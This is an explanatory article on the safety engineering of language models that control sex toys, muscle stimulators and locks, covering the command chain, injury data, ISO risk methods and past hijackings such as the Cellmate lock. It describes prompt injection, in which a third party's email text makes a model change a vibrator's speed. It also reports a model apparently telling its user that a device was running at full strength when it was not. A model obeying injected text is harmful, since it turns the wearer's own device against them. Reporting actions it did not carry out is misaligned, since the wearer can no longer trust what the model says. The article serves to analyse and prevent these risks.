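# Safety engineering for language models that control devices on users' bodies

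## How a conversational model comes to control a device on the body

Conversational AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in text (and often speech and images) and produce text. They affect the physical world only when a developer connects them to software that carries out commands. Since 2023, companies and hobbyists have been connecting them to devices that people wear on or in the body. Most are vibrators and other sex toys, but at least one is a set of electrodes that makes hand muscles contract. Engineers call the part that acts on the body the actuator, which may be a motor, heater, pump or electrode. Safety engineering for such a system means working out how it can hurt the wearer, then designing it to make injuries rare and minor.

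Remote control of these devices is older than the chatbots. The Mozilla Foundation's *Motorbunny & Link Controller* (2021) describes a motorised saddle that its owner could already run by voice through Siri or let someone else run over the internet. A language model can also interpret a vague request and turn it into a number for the motor.

### One command, from the wearer's words to the motor

The following discussion uses an invented example. Someone wears a small vibrator that receives Bluetooth commands from their phone. An assistant, a language model in a chat app on the phone, has two tools. One sets the vibrator to an intensity between 0 and 1 for a given number of seconds, and the other stops it. The wearer's partner, who lives in another city, can also control the vibrator through their own app. The assistant can read the wearer's messages too, because the wearer uses it for chores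 like answering email. The components of this example are real. Glama's *mcp-buttplug*, a directory page for a hobby program that lets Claude control sex toys, also lists connectors for Gmail and Slack.

Suppose the wearer asks for something gentle for half a minute. If they spoke, the app may first convert the speech to text, which loses most of the tone of voice. The model then receives the words, the earlier conversation and a description of each tool. It responds by writing a tool call, which is a structured command for outside software, rather than the model, to run. In this case it might write `set_intensity(level=0.3, seconds=30)`.

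In the worked example on the Glama page, a request for a gentle pulse becomes an intensity of 0.3, but that number is a guess. Implexa's *Universal Intimate Device Control via Intiface*, a set of written instructions for AI agents, classes 0.1 to 0.2 as gentle and 0.3 as medium. Neither scale accounts for how strong the motor is or where it sits on the body, and the model has no information about either unless someone supplies it.

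Most of the public connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for linking models to outside software. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026), and the project reports that developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools. It gives the app a list with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the kinds of value it accepts. When the model writes a tool call, the app forwards it to the server, the server carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation for the model to read. The chip maker Espressif (2025) describes the same loop for connected home devices, and the protocol handles a vibrator in the same way.

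Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the model to use a tool whenever the conversation seems to call for it. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. It does require servers to check their inputs and limit how often a tool runs. Confirming every change in a vibrator's intensity would be so tiresome that developers have an obvious reason to ask for permission only once. A tool can also pause mid-call to ask the user a question, so a possible compromise is to do this only for unusually strong or long requests.

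Two details of the protocol matter more when a tool controls a motor than when it fetches a weather report. When a value is out of range, the server should return an error that helps the model correct itself and try again. If the maximum intensity is 1, a model that mistakenly requests 3 might receive an error and retry with 1, a valid command that runs the motor at full power. The protocol also keeps no session between calls, so a connector has to keep its own record of the motor's activity to refuse an hour of use requested in ten-minute pieces.

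Next the command reaches the software that communicates with the hardware. For hobby projects this is usually Buttplug, an open-source project that began in 2017 so that one program could control toys from many manufacturers. Despite its name, it supports many other kinds of device. *Architecture*, part of the project's documentation, divides the system into a client, which is any application that sends commands, and a server, which finds the devices and translates each command into the manufacturer's own format. Most people run the server as an app called Intiface Central.

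Buttplug's commands are generic. *The Buttplug Intimate Device Control Protocol* gives the example of two vibrators from different makers, one connected by Bluetooth and the other by USB, that respond to the same vibration command. The command carries a whole number within a range that the device advertises, so an intensity of 0.3 becomes step 6 on a device with twenty steps. The server checks each command against the device's capabilities before it reaches the hardware, according to the code notes in Nonpolynomial Labs' *Buttplug sex toy control library*.

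Step 6 doesn't specify a speed or force in physical units, so a number can pass that check and every other check in the software and still be far too much for the machine that receives it. A heating element also gets a step rather than a temperature, because the project hardly ever has information about how hot a device can become. *OutputCmd and OutputType* warns developers about sending the same power signal to a vibrator and to a motorised thrusting machine, and suggests letting users set speed limits for each device.

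The server's command reaches the device by radio, sometimes after passing through other machines. Socket's *tactus-mcp*, a listing for a connector that its developer last updated in June 2026, describes a setup in which everything runs on one computer and Intiface maintains the Bluetooth link. The hobby tool in AIDHD's *Lovense > Claude phone app Bridge v 2.0* (2026) sends commands from Claude to a computer, then to a phone, and then to the toy. In the invented case, the partner's commands arrive over the internet and the wearer's phone relays them to the device, so the phone has to stay close to it. Hytto's *Lovense Remote*, the app-store page for the Lovense brand's control app, gives the range as up to 30 feet with a clear line of sight and 5 to 10 feet in all directions.

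The last software in the chain is the firmware, the program stored on the device's own chip. It receives the radio message and sets the power to the motor. It receives less context than any other stage, usually just a number with no information about the conversation that led to it. If the phone's battery dies while the motor is at full power, only the firmware or the wearer can stop it. Buttplug's server can stop every device when the controlling application disconnects, but not after the radio link is lost. Some commands leave even more to the device. When a device must move to a position over a set time, Buttplug sends the target and the duration, and the hardware controls the movement.

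### What comes back

Devices send little information back. Some report button presses, pressure or motion, and some report battery level and signal strength. But according to *The Buttplug Intimate Device Control Protocol*, no supported device reports when it has completed a command, and most don't reveal which firmware version they run. The page attributes this to the devices being cheap products from companies that "may not even have engineering departments". The server replies "Ok" to a successful command and returns an error for a failed one. Because the device doesn't confirm that it carried out the command, "Ok" can mean only that the server handled the message without detecting a fault.

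In the notes to ConAcademy's *buttplug-mcp* (2025), one of the first chat connectors, Evan Wies describes asking a small model to run device 0 at full strength. The model's reply included a message saying that the device was vibrating at full strength, but it wasn't moving. The message appears inside the model's own output, so the model may well have made it up instead of passing on something the connector sent, though a wearer couldn't tell which from the message.

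Wies called the connector unstable and admitted that nobody had truly tested it end to end, so the episode is weak evidence about later connectors. But the developer of Tactus, the newer connector on Socket's listing, describes a similar problem as a known limitation. If the Bluetooth link degrades and Intiface doesn't detect it, commands may appear to succeed while the device is unresponsive.

A motor that fails to start is mostly an annoyance, but one that fails to stop matters much more. Tactus is right to retry a stop command that it can't confirm, though a confirmation from the server doesn't show that the motor has stopped. The wearer is therefore the best source of information about what the device is doing, because they can feel it. In most of these designs, the model gets that information only if the wearer reports it.

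### Products on sale

Lovense offers the clearest examples among sex toy makers. In 2023 it added a "pleasure companion" based on ChatGPT to its app, Hypebae's *Lovense Is Using ChatGPT To Create the Perfect Pleasure Companion* reported. The user chose a type of story and its characters, and Lovense said that a more intense story would produce a stronger reaction from the toy, according to B&T's *It's Finally Happened*.

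The company's later AI Companion is closer to the invented case. A user chats with a character they have designed, and if a toy is connected, the companion supposedly adjusts the toy's movements in real time based on the tone of the conversation. Erotic Trade Only's *Lovense unveils AI companion* repeats the company's own description, which doesn't name a model or explain how tone becomes motion. A language model might be issuing tool calls, or much simpler software might be scoring the mood of the text and looking up a speed. The difference matters for safety because a lookup table can produce only the settings somebody put in it, whereas a model with tools can combine any permitted values in any order, including combinations nobody tested.

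Talking dolls are following the same route. Engadget's *Lovense launches an AI 'companion doll' at CES* reported that Lovense showed a doll at the 2026 CES trade show with memory of past conversations and a Bluetooth link to the company's other products. It had no price or release date. *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (Fullerton, 2026) reported that 12 owners were testing RealDoll's next robots in October. The robots are planned to share one AI memory with the app and handheld toys.

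Other products are called "AI-powered" although no one has described a language model controlling their motors. One is the Kai Pro, which went on sale in June 2026 and was covered in *Honey Play Box to Release AI-Powered 'Kai Pro' Smart Stroker* (Cachapero, 2026). The article describes optional AI features that answer questions about wellness and relationships. It presents voice control as a separate feature and does not connect the question-answering to the device's movement. A toy can also run automatically without any conversation. *Lovense Launches Interactive World Cup 'Match Intensity' Mode* (Cachapero, 2026) reports that Lovense's World Cup mode drives toys from live match events.

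The word "AI" on the box is a poor guide to a product's risks. A chatbot that only answers questions can give bad advice, but it can't run the motor, even if the same app controls it. Assessing the risks requires knowing whether a model's output reaches the actuator, and manufacturers' announcements are often too vague to show this.

### Hobby connectors

Hobbyists publish their code, so their projects show much more clearly how a general-purpose chat model controls a device. Wies's connector from April 2025 offered a single tool that took a device number, a strength and optionally a choice of motor. It had no duration setting or separate stop command, so the model had to set the strength to 0 to turn the device off. To make up for this, Implexa's instructions for agents that use the connector include a rule to always stop the device after a timed session.

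That rule is an instruction to the model, and it works only if something prompts the model when the time is up, because a chat model produces nothing between messages. If the wearer asks for thirty seconds and then goes quiet, the motor may keep running unless the surrounding program keeps time. The invented assistant handles this better because its command includes the number of seconds, so ordinary software can do the counting.

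Later connectors offer more features. The one on Glama's page has timed pulses, gradual ramps and a stop command. It also works with Xbox, PlayStation and Switch controllers, so people can test the whole chain on a device nobody wears. Tactus can stop one device or all of them, and it shuts off a motor that has run for ten minutes without a new command. It also caps intensity, but the default cap is full power, so it has no effect until the user lowers it.

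AIDHD's author says the bridge is unsuitable for people who just want a remote control. Its purpose is to let Claude decide intensity, patterns and timing from the conversation. For users who want Claude to make these decisions, a safeguard that asks them to approve each command would defeat the purpose. Limits on intensity and duration would still leave Claude most of its freedom to decide.

These are small projects. Tactus, for example, had 23 downloads a week according to Socket's listing. But through Buttplug, a single connector works with more than 750 kinds of device, so a person who already owns a compatible toy needs only free software to let a chat model control it.

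### Human Operator

Human Operator, the best-known prototype outside the sex-toy trade, moves a hand using electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), in which current applied through the skin makes a muscle contract. A student team built it in 48 hours at a hackathon scheduled for 6–8 March (MIT Media Lab, *HARD MODE*, 2026) and won the Learn track. Physiotherapists already use EMS, as Min notes in *What if AI could move your hand?*, but using a language model to choose the movement is new.

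On its website, *We gave AI a body*, the Human Operator team explains that the wearer says what they want to do while a head-mounted camera films the scene in front of them. The program sends both to Claude, which returns a plan for a hand movement. According to the Human Operator code notes, a small server program then passes the plan by cable to an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist control board. The Arduino opens and closes relays (electrically operated switches) that send current to electrodes for the index, middle or little finger. A separate program lets a person set the strength, frequency and pulse width by hand during calibration.

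In demonstrations of MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator*, the system makes a user's hand wave, form an "OK" sign and play a simple melody. The project's website also promises that users can "learn anything, instantly", but the demonstrations show only brief movements, not whether users can play the melody afterwards without stimulation. For research on such questions, *Human Operator* refers readers to Pedro Lopes's lab at the University of Chicago, which has worked in this area for over a decade.

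The camera, the only sensor on the parts list, gives Human Operator slightly better feedback than a vibrator has, because a later image can show whether the hand moved. An image can't show how much current is flowing or whether it hurts. The code notes describe commands triggered by speech and others triggered when the camera detects a physical interaction, so a movement might begin without a new request from the wearer. Pulling the device off, the usual last resort, is also less reliable here, because a person with electrodes on one arm can rely only on the other hand, whereas a vibrator can be removed with either.

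### Four failures

Go back to the wearer with the vibrator, the assistant and the partner in another city. Four different failures can make the motor do something the wearer doesn't want:

- Someone whom neither the wearer nor the system has authorised gets control of the vibrator, which is remote hijacking.
- The assistant opens a message from a third party, the model treats the text as an instruction instead of as content, and the vibrator changes speed; this is prompt injection.
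- Nobody attacks anything, and the model issues a wrong command all the same, such as 0.9 when the wearer wanted 0.2.
- The wearer no longer agrees to what is happening, and the system takes their silence, or a yes from ten minutes ago, as evidence that they do.

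## What these devices can do to a body

All four failures end with an actuator doing something it shouldn't, and how serious that is depends on the actuator. A vibrator that runs for ten extra minutes is usually a nuisance, but a locked ring that stays on for two extra days can kill the wearer.

Makers of medical devices compare such dangers using ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), makers of other products can use the standard too. Whether the law requires them to depends largely on what they claim a product is for.

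### Hazard, harm and risk

Suppose the wearer of the invented vibrator falls asleep while it is running, and the casing slowly warms up. In ISO's terms, the heat is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. It would be a hazard even if the vibrator were running on a table. A hazardous situation begins when the warm casing rests against skin, because a person is then exposed to the hazard. If the skin burns, the burn is the harm. Severity is how bad the burn is, and risk combines that severity with the probability of a burn.

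A wrong command isn't on this list. Johner Institute, a consultancy, points out that incorrect information on a medical display can't injure anyone directly but can be one link in a chain of causes that ends in an injury. The same is true of wrong commands, hijacking and prompt injection. A designer who records the hazard as "heat" rather than "hijacking" will ask how hot the casing can get once a stranger is in, as well as how to keep strangers out.

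Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* splits the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm, and the overall probability is P1 × P2. In an invented example, a hot casing ends up against skin in one session out of 10,000, and one in 50 of those episodes causes a burn, which gives one burn per 500,000 sessions. Connecting a language model to a vibrator mostly changes P1, since P2 and the severity of the harm depend mostly on the hardware and the body.

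### Reducing the risk

A manufacturer that follows ISO 14971 starts with a plan that must include its criteria for acceptable risk. The standard doesn't set the acceptable level, so two companies could both follow it and disagree about whether to sell the same device.

The manufacturer then describes the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee, identifies the hazards, and works out which sequences of events could expose someone to them. It estimates each risk separately, even for mild injuries, because a frequent mild injury can be a bigger risk than a severe one that almost never happens. This analysis usually excludes sabotage, but van Vroonhoven includes hacking because manufacturers can often foresee it.

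If a risk is too high, there is a fixed order for reducing it:

1. Change the design so that the hazardous situation can't arise, for example by choosing a motor too weak to injure anyone at full power.
2. Add a protective measure, such as a switch that cuts the power when the casing gets hot.
3. Give the user information, such as a warning not to fall asleep with the device running.

Warnings come last because they work only if someone reads and obeys them. An instruction telling a language model to be gentle seems closer to a warning than to a protective measure, because it also works only if the operator, in this case the model, follows it.

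The manufacturer then estimates the remaining, or residual, risk and checks that its fixes haven't created new dangers. If the residual risk is still too high and nothing more is practicable, the device may still be acceptable if its benefits outweigh that risk. Otherwise the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its use or abandon it. It also has to consider all the residual risks together. One of van Vroonhoven's examples is a single measure that controls two independent risks. If a phone app provides both the intensity limit and the stop button, for instance, one crash could remove both.

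After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer must actively look for evidence that it got any of this wrong. ISO's *Sex toys* (2021), a separate standard with a similar process, notes that users may be too embarrassed to report problems.

### Vibration and heat

Ordinary vibrator use appears to be safe and may even be good for people. In *The Role of Vibrators in Women's Pelvic Health*, a three-month pilot study, 79 women enrolled and 53 finished. Their sexual function improved and their pain scores fell, but women whom the vibrator bothered may have been more likely to drop out. The participants also followed a protocol, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when software runs the motor for much longer than anyone intended.

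There is less guidance on excessive use. ISO's sex toy standard requires manufacturers to assess vibration, but for its effects it refers them to standards such as ISO 5349, which covers vibration reaching the hands from power tools. Toys that run on mains power need an automatic time limit or a stated maximum duration. This rule doesn't cover battery-powered toys like the one in the invented case, which might stop only when the battery runs out. The effects of friction also accumulate, so a part that rubs harmlessly for five minutes can chafe after an hour.

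Heat is easier to quantify. In the final draft of its sex toy standard, ISO (2021) recommends that heated surfaces stay at or below 41 °C and forbids them to exceed 48 °C. The heater has to turn itself off early enough that any further warming doesn't take the surface past the upper limit. This cut-off belongs in the device itself, because Buttplug sends a heater a step number rather than a temperature. A surface that is fine to touch briefly can also burn skin that rests on it for long enough.

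A battery can also overheat when the motor is off and no one has sent a command. ISO's electrical safety requirements therefore cover the charger and charging.

### Penetration and retention

With a thrusting machine, force and depth probably matter more than time, because a single stroke could cause injury. *Unusual Case of a Missing Vibrator Device in the Pelvis* explains that an object that goes through the vaginal wall will usually enter the abdominal cavity, where it can injure the bowel. In the rectum, an object can perforate the wall or lodge too high for emergency staff to remove safely. A person pushing by hand can feel resistance and stop, but a motor following a position command may keep pushing unless its designer gave it a way to detect resistance. ISO's sex toy standard also requires parts to lock in place if they could be dangerous when loose, and gives a machine with replaceable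 attachments as an example.

Most of the available injury data concerns objects that get stuck. *Rectal Foreign Bodies* (Sheets, Waldrop and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,806 visits for objects stuck in the rectum at a sample of US emergency departments from 2012 to 2021. Massage devices and vibrators were the most common objects, at 22.7%. They made up 34.4% of the objects in patients whom hospitals admitted, observed or transferred, compared with 18.4% in patients who went home. Nobody died in the emergency department. *Retained sex toys* reports that sex toys accounted for 40% of the retained rectal objects that one large Stockholm hospital removed under anaesthesia, and for six of the eight cases that needed open abdominal surgery.

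These injuries are serious, but better software would do little to prevent them. The Stockholm researchers suggest that a safety string or a large enough stopper could have prevented them. Either would help no matter who was controlling the motor.

### Electric current

EMS, which Human Operator uses to move a wearer's fingers, can injure a healthy person in one session. *Electromyostimulation-Induced Rhabdomyolysis* (Mallek, Kechida and Jellad, 2025) describes a 36-year-old man who spent 25 minutes in a whole-body EMS suit at an average intensity of 70 out of 100. Three days later, a routine blood test found 19,534 units per litre of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle and normally measures a few hundred at most. He had rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can cause kidney failure. He felt no pain or weakness, and his results were normal again after six days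 of rest and extra fluids. The paper also reviews the case of a 19-year-old footballer whose creatine kinase reached 240,000 after a 20-minute EMS session and two ordinary training sessions. He needed intensive care.

People normally stop exercising when they are exhausted, but electric current can keep their muscles working. *Whole-Body Electromyostimulation*, a journal editorial, warns that EMS bypasses the body's usual protection against overload and that stimulating even a small area might cause severe muscle breakdown. Human Operator probably carries much less of this risk than a full suit because it works far less muscle. Its wearer would still be unwise to rely on pain as a warning, because the man in the suit felt no pain.

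*Revised contraindications for the use of non-medical WB-electromyostimulation* (von Stengel, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 27 reports on people with serious illnesses. None reported an adverse effect from the stimulation, though four didn't address the question. The review didn't count raised creatine kinase without clinical relevance, so it might not have counted the man in the suit. Still, the results suggest that severe harm is uncommon when someone competent is supervising.

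Some people shouldn't use EMS at all. The German group's absolute contraindications for whole-body EMS outside medicine include:

- pacemakers and other electrical implants, and irregular heart rhythms
- arterial disease, untreated high blood pressure, and stents or bypasses less than six months old
- pregnancy
- epilepsy and other neurological diseases
- severe bleeding disorders, hernias of the abdominal wall or groin, and recent surgery where the current would flow
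- acute illness or infection, and being under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

People with diabetes or cancer need a doctor's approval. Teslasuit sells an EMS suit, and its *Safety note* gives some of the reasoning. Stimulation might further destabilise an irregular heartbeat, and in someone with a clotting disorder a strong contraction might dislodge a clot. The concern about pregnancy is theoretical, as the company knows of no evidence of harm to a fetus.

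Even small stimulators can cause problems for people with implants. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's electrical activity and delivers a shock when it detects a deadly rhythm. *Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillation Detection of Ventricular Fibrillation* describes a man who used a skin-electrode stimulator for back pain. His implant mistook the electrical noise for a deadly rhythm, but the noise stopped before the implant delivered a shock. The patient in *An “UninTENSional” Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shock* (Turner and Singh, 2018) did get an unnecessary shock. Keeping the stimulator far from the heart might not be enough protection. The patient in *Multiple inappropriate implantable cardiac defibrillator therapies in rapid succession* had used one on his feet, but he felt a jolt a few minutes later, while plugging in his phone, so the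 stimulator may not have been the cause.

Electrode placement determines which tissue the current crosses. A setting that bends a finger when the pads are on the forearm could be dangerous across the chest, and Teslasuit forbids electrodes on the head. A language model can't account for the wearer having moved a pad, having a pacemaker or having been drinking unless someone tells it or a sensor detects it. Asking once during setup wouldn't be enough, because the wearer may drink later. Both Teslasuit and the German group want another person to supervise. Teslasuit's first instruction in an emergency is to unplug the suit, which a language model can't do.

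### Pressure, suction and locks

A tight ring around the penis lets blood in more easily than out. The tissue swells, which makes the ring tighter, and eventually fresh blood can't get in either. Suction from a pump also draws blood and fluid into tissue and can bruise it, but the clearest evidence on how time affects such injuries comes from rings.

*Penis Ring Injuries Treated at Emergency Departments* (2021) counted 162 injuries in a sample of US hospitals from 2000 to 2019, equivalent to about 6,344 nationally. The ring was stuck in about three-quarters of cases, and 82% of patients went home after treatment or an examination. Other cases can be much more serious. *Penile and Scrotal Strangulation due to Metal Rings* (Patel, Schulman and colleagues, 2018) describes a 43-year-old man who had worn a metal ring for 24 hours and recovered fully. It also describes a 74-year-old man with cirrhosis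 and diabetes who had worn his for more than 48 hours. Surgeons removed it, but he died of sepsis.

The harm depends on how a device is removed as well as how long it stays on. In other cases that Patel and colleagues collected, one man recovered without lasting damage after nine days in a metal ring, while another, trapped for only 12 hours, was permanently injured because the electric grinder that freed him burned his urethra. ISO's sex toy standard requires that a device enclosing the genitals be safely removable with ordinary household tools, such as pliers, if the wearer can't take it off.

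An electronic lock adds a new way to get stuck, because the wearer may need a phone, a server or another person to open it. The danger is real, as strangers showed when they took control of the Cellmate, an internet-connected chastity lock.

### What the injury figures leave out

None of these studies separately counts injuries from connected devices, let alone from devices controlled by AI. The American figures for rings and rectal objects come from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects records from about 100 hospitals. *Comparing Musculoskeletal Injuries across Dance and Gymnastics in Adolescent Females* lists what the system records, including the product, the diagnosis, the body part and a description of up to 142 characters. No field records who or what was controlling the product. The system also excludes injuries from medical devices, according to *Age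 as a determinant of trampoline-related oral-facial-head injuries*, so it would miss injuries from some muscle stimulators.

Most of the data also predates the hobby connectors of 2025. Embarrassment hides some injuries, and *Bringing sex toys out of the dark* notes that it makes people delay treatment, which can turn a small injury into a serious one. The figures therefore help estimate severity and, to some extent, P2, but they can't show how often a language model creates a hazardous situation.

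### One fault, three devices

In this hypothetical example, the final command is lost in one of every 1,000 sessions with each device, so P1 is the same throughout. The vibrator and the muscle stimulator then don't receive "stop", and the lock doesn't receive "open". All the numbers below are illustrative and don't come from injury data. Minor injuries heal without treatment, major injuries need hospital care, and critical injuries threaten life or cause permanent damage.

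| Device and wearer | Possible harm | P2 | Harms per million sessions | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibrator | Chafed skin | 1 in 20 | 50 | Minor |
| Muscle stimulator, healthy wearer | Muscle breakdown | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | Major |
| Muscle stimulator, wearer with a defibrillator | Unnecessary shock to the heart | 1 in 20 | 50 | Critical |
| Lock on a ring the wearer can cut | Temporary swelling | 1 in 20 | 50 | Minor |
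| Lock on a hardened steel ring | Tissue death | 1 in 100 | 10 | Critical |

The software fault is the same in every row of the table. Its effect is trivial for the vibrator, because the wearer can nearly always take it off. The same muscle stimulator is far more dangerous for some wearers than for others, and a lock is far more dangerous when made of some metals than others.

Multiplying a severity score by how often an injury happens can put the wrong hazard first, because the scores only rank the injuries. A score of 1 for minor and 3 for critical doesn't mean that losing tissue is three times as bad as sore skin. With those scores, the vibrator gets 50 and the steel lock gets 30, which wrongly suggests that the manufacturer should fix the chafing before the tissue death. ISO defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, which doesn't require multiplying them.

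If the model sends 0.9 when the wearer wanted 0.2, the vibrator is startling, the muscle stimulator may cause a painful contraction, and a thrusting machine could cause an internal injury before anyone reacts. The lock is either open or shut, so its danger comes entirely from how long it stays shut. Limiting only intensity would therefore not make the lock safer, and it would not remove much of the risk from heat, friction and muscle stimulation.

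### Psychological harm

If a stranger takes over someone's vibrator for ten seconds at its lowest setting, the wearer isn't physically hurt, so the incident would not appear in a table of physical injuries. But the wearer may feel violated, and for some people the effects could last for years.

ISO's definition of harm can include psychological harm, since it covers damage to health without specifying physical health. Psychological harm is harder to place on a severity scale. Van Vroonhoven's suggested levels run from discomfort, through temporary injuries, to permanent impairment and threats to life. Lasting trauma could count as an impairment, and a brief fright as discomfort. Manufacturers can also write their own levels, and could include descriptions such as "avoids intimacy for months".

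Estimating which level applies would be hard even with better descriptions. Temperature and contact time give a reasonable idea of how severe a burn is, but almost no idea of how severe a violation is, because the same ten seconds of contact might be welcome from a partner and traumatic from a stranger. People also differ in ways a manufacturer can't foresee. Teslasuit warns that its suit's unusual sensations could be traumatic for some people with mental health conditions, and that their reactions can't be predicted. The need for medical care is also a poor measure of severity when shame keeps people away from doctors.

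ISO's sex toy standard partly addresses this problem. When a manufacturer can't estimate the probability of a harm, it must still list the possible consequences and consider them when it evaluates and controls the risks. A sensible manufacturer would list unauthorised control as a serious harm at every intensity, even the lowest, and wouldn't let a low score for physical harm offset it. Some people would call unauthorised control a wrong even if the wearer never finds out and suffers no ill effects. A risk table doesn't cover wrongs that cause no harm, so the rule against them has to come from somewhere else.

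## Who may command the device, and how strangers have gained control

Keeping strangers out requires authentication, which checks who is sending a command, and authorisation, which checks whether that sender may issue it. In the invented example, a password authenticates the partner in another city. The wearer's settings might then authorise them to change the vibrator's intensity, but only in the evening and never above 0.6.

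A product can verify who a user is but fail to check which devices that user may control. Fortune (2026) reported that a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He had a genuine security token, a piece of data that proved he owned his vacuum. DJI's servers apparently never checked which vacuums were his, and they accepted the token for nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, which gave him access to their cameras and microphones. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI, so finding such mistakes probably takes less expertise than it used to.

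Both checks matter at every point where a command can enter the system. For the invented vibrator, those points are its Bluetooth radio, the server that relays the partner's commands, and the chat app. A strong password on the partner's account won't keep strangers out if the vibrator accepts commands from any phone within range.

The location of the security gap also affects how many people a stranger can reach. A stranger has to be near the wearer to exploit a weak radio link, but can exploit a weak server from another country and might be able to command every device the company has sold.

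### What counts as hijacking

In remote hijacking, neither the wearer nor the system has authorised the person in control. If a server lets a stranger in because of a coding mistake, that doesn't count as authorisation.

In a data leak, the stranger might read the wearer's messages or learn when the wearer uses the vibrator, but can't control it. The motor behaves normally, so the wearer has no way to notice. Leaks and hijackings often have the same cause, since one account usually gives access to both the data and the controls.

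Suppose the partner promises to use the vibrator only at home, then turns it on during the wearer's job interview. This is misuse, and it may be a serious violation, but it isn't hijacking, because the partner logged in with access the wearer had granted. Better passwords wouldn't help, but narrower permissions might, such as access that expires after one evening. Similarly, a former partner's access may still work after the wearer has withdrawn permission, so the app needs to let the wearer revoke access immediately.

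If the partner hands their phone to a friend, the friend is a hijacker, because neither the wearer nor the system has authorised them. Every check still succeeds, because the server authenticates only the account, not the person using the phone. The abstract for *Breaking the Internet of Vibrating Things* (2016), a talk on hacking vibrators listed on InfoconDB, raised the question of how users can know who is really in control. Security measures can't fully solve this problem, and deceiving the wearer about who is in control also undermines their consent.

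Prompt injection does not compromise the device's credentials. The wearer has authorised the assistant to run the vibrator, so a stranger who hides an instruction in an email can control it without logging in to anything. Changing the wearer's passwords would not help, because the vibrator receives the command from a legitimate sender. A hijacker can instead bypass the model completely, and the model's safeguards then offer no protection.

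Connecting a language model to a toy doesn't replace the toy's radio, app or server. Any weaknesses in them remain, so security disclosures from before chatbots were added are still relevant.

### We-Vibe, 2016–2017

In August 2016, two researchers known as goldfisk and follower gave a talk about the We-Vibe 4 Plus at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Couples can control this vibrator through a phone app, together or apart. SiliconANGLE's *Intercepted IoT* (2016) reported that an attacker who intercepted the vibrator could control it remotely. The wearer might therefore be unable to tell a stranger's commands from a partner's. According to the headline of The Next Web's *Hackers can remotely activate your smart vibrator* (2016), hackers could also find out how often the owner used it.

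The slides in Internet of Dongs' *IoD Talk Hackfest 2016* (2016) describe an independent survey of every remotely controllable sex toy that the speaker could find online. The speaker had enough material for a DEF CON talk, but goldfisk and follower submitted a nearly identical one, with results that "mirrored" the speaker's "perfectly". The survey grew into the Internet of Dongs, a project that helps researchers report flaws to sex toy companies. The project later dealt with both Qiui and Lovense.

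The lawsuit that followed was about privacy. Roberts (2017), in *Sex Toy Maker Pays $3.75 Million to Settle ‘Smart’ Vibrator Lawsuit*, reported that the manufacturer's own app was collecting data on customers' vibrator use, including its frequency and the temperature and intensity settings. Two customers sued anonymously, and in March 2017 the company agreed to pay C$5 million. People who had used the app could claim up to $10,000 each, and those who had only bought a connected vibrator could claim up to $199.

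The company stressed that no outsider had hacked its customers' data. It also said that it had improved its privacy notice, given customers more choice over what they shared, and "increased app security". That might include a fix for the takeover, but the statement is too vague to confirm one. The Conversation discussed the takeover and the lawsuit together, but the company paid to settle claims about the data it had collected itself, not about strangers being able to run the motor.

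### Bluetooth toys, 2017

The next year Pen Test Partners, a British security company, showed that a stranger could take control of the Lovense Hush, a butt plug, over Bluetooth. A phone could connect to the toy without a PIN or password. Alex Lomas, one of the company's researchers, described walking through Berlin and detecting a Hush that was ready to connect. Someone wearing one in public might have felt it start without knowing which passer-by was responsible.

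Lovense acknowledged the hack, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Lovense Edge*, which doesn't mention a fix. One simple remedy for this kind of flaw is to make the owner press a button on the toy before a new phone can connect. This would keep out a stranger across the street but not a partner who connects through the wearer's phone.

Pen Test Partners also told Lovense in 2017 that one of its apps exposed users' email addresses and didn't encrypt their chats. Lovense ignored that report, according to Kaspersky's *Lovense vulnerabilities*. The exposed addresses became a much bigger problem in 2025.

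### The Cellmate lock, 2020–2021

The Cellmate is a chastity lock made by the Chinese company Qiui. It encloses the penis in a tube that locks onto a ring around the base of the genitals, and the wearer can let someone else control the lock through an app. In 2020 Pen Test Partners discovered that Qiui's server didn't check who was sending it requests. Lomas (2020) explained in *Smart male chastity lock cock-up* that anyone could have remotely locked every Cellmate and stopped the wearers from opening them.

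The lock had no manual release, so a trapped wearer might have needed an angle grinder to remove it. A grinder can itself cause permanent damage, as in one of the ring injuries collected by Patel and colleagues. The server also leaked names, phone numbers, passwords, private chats and the exact locations where people had opened the app. Lomas warned that this could expose users to the police in countries with oppressive laws, and thought attackers were more likely to exploit the data than the lock.

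Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. This practice, called coordinated or responsible disclosure, protects users while the company works on a fix, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to finish. Researchers typically allow about three months, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

Pen Test Partners gave Qiui almost six months to fix the problems. The company replied quickly to the first message, sent on 20 April 2020, and in June it released an app that had to authenticate its requests. But it left the old, unprotected part of its server running, and the new part still gave out users' exact locations. Qiui told a journalist it had only $50,000. In July Pen Test Partners contacted two British retailers, one of which stopped selling the lock. Qiui then told the retailers it would fix the remaining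 problems in August, but it didn't, and in all it missed three deadlines it had set itself.

The researchers couldn't ask Qiui to shut down the leaking server until it was safe, as they normally would, because anyone wearing a Cellmate at the time would have been locked in. Another researcher had independently found a flaw in the password reset and was also struggling to get Qiui's attention. Lomas concluded that others would probably find the flaws too. His company published its findings on 6 October, leaving out significant technical details.

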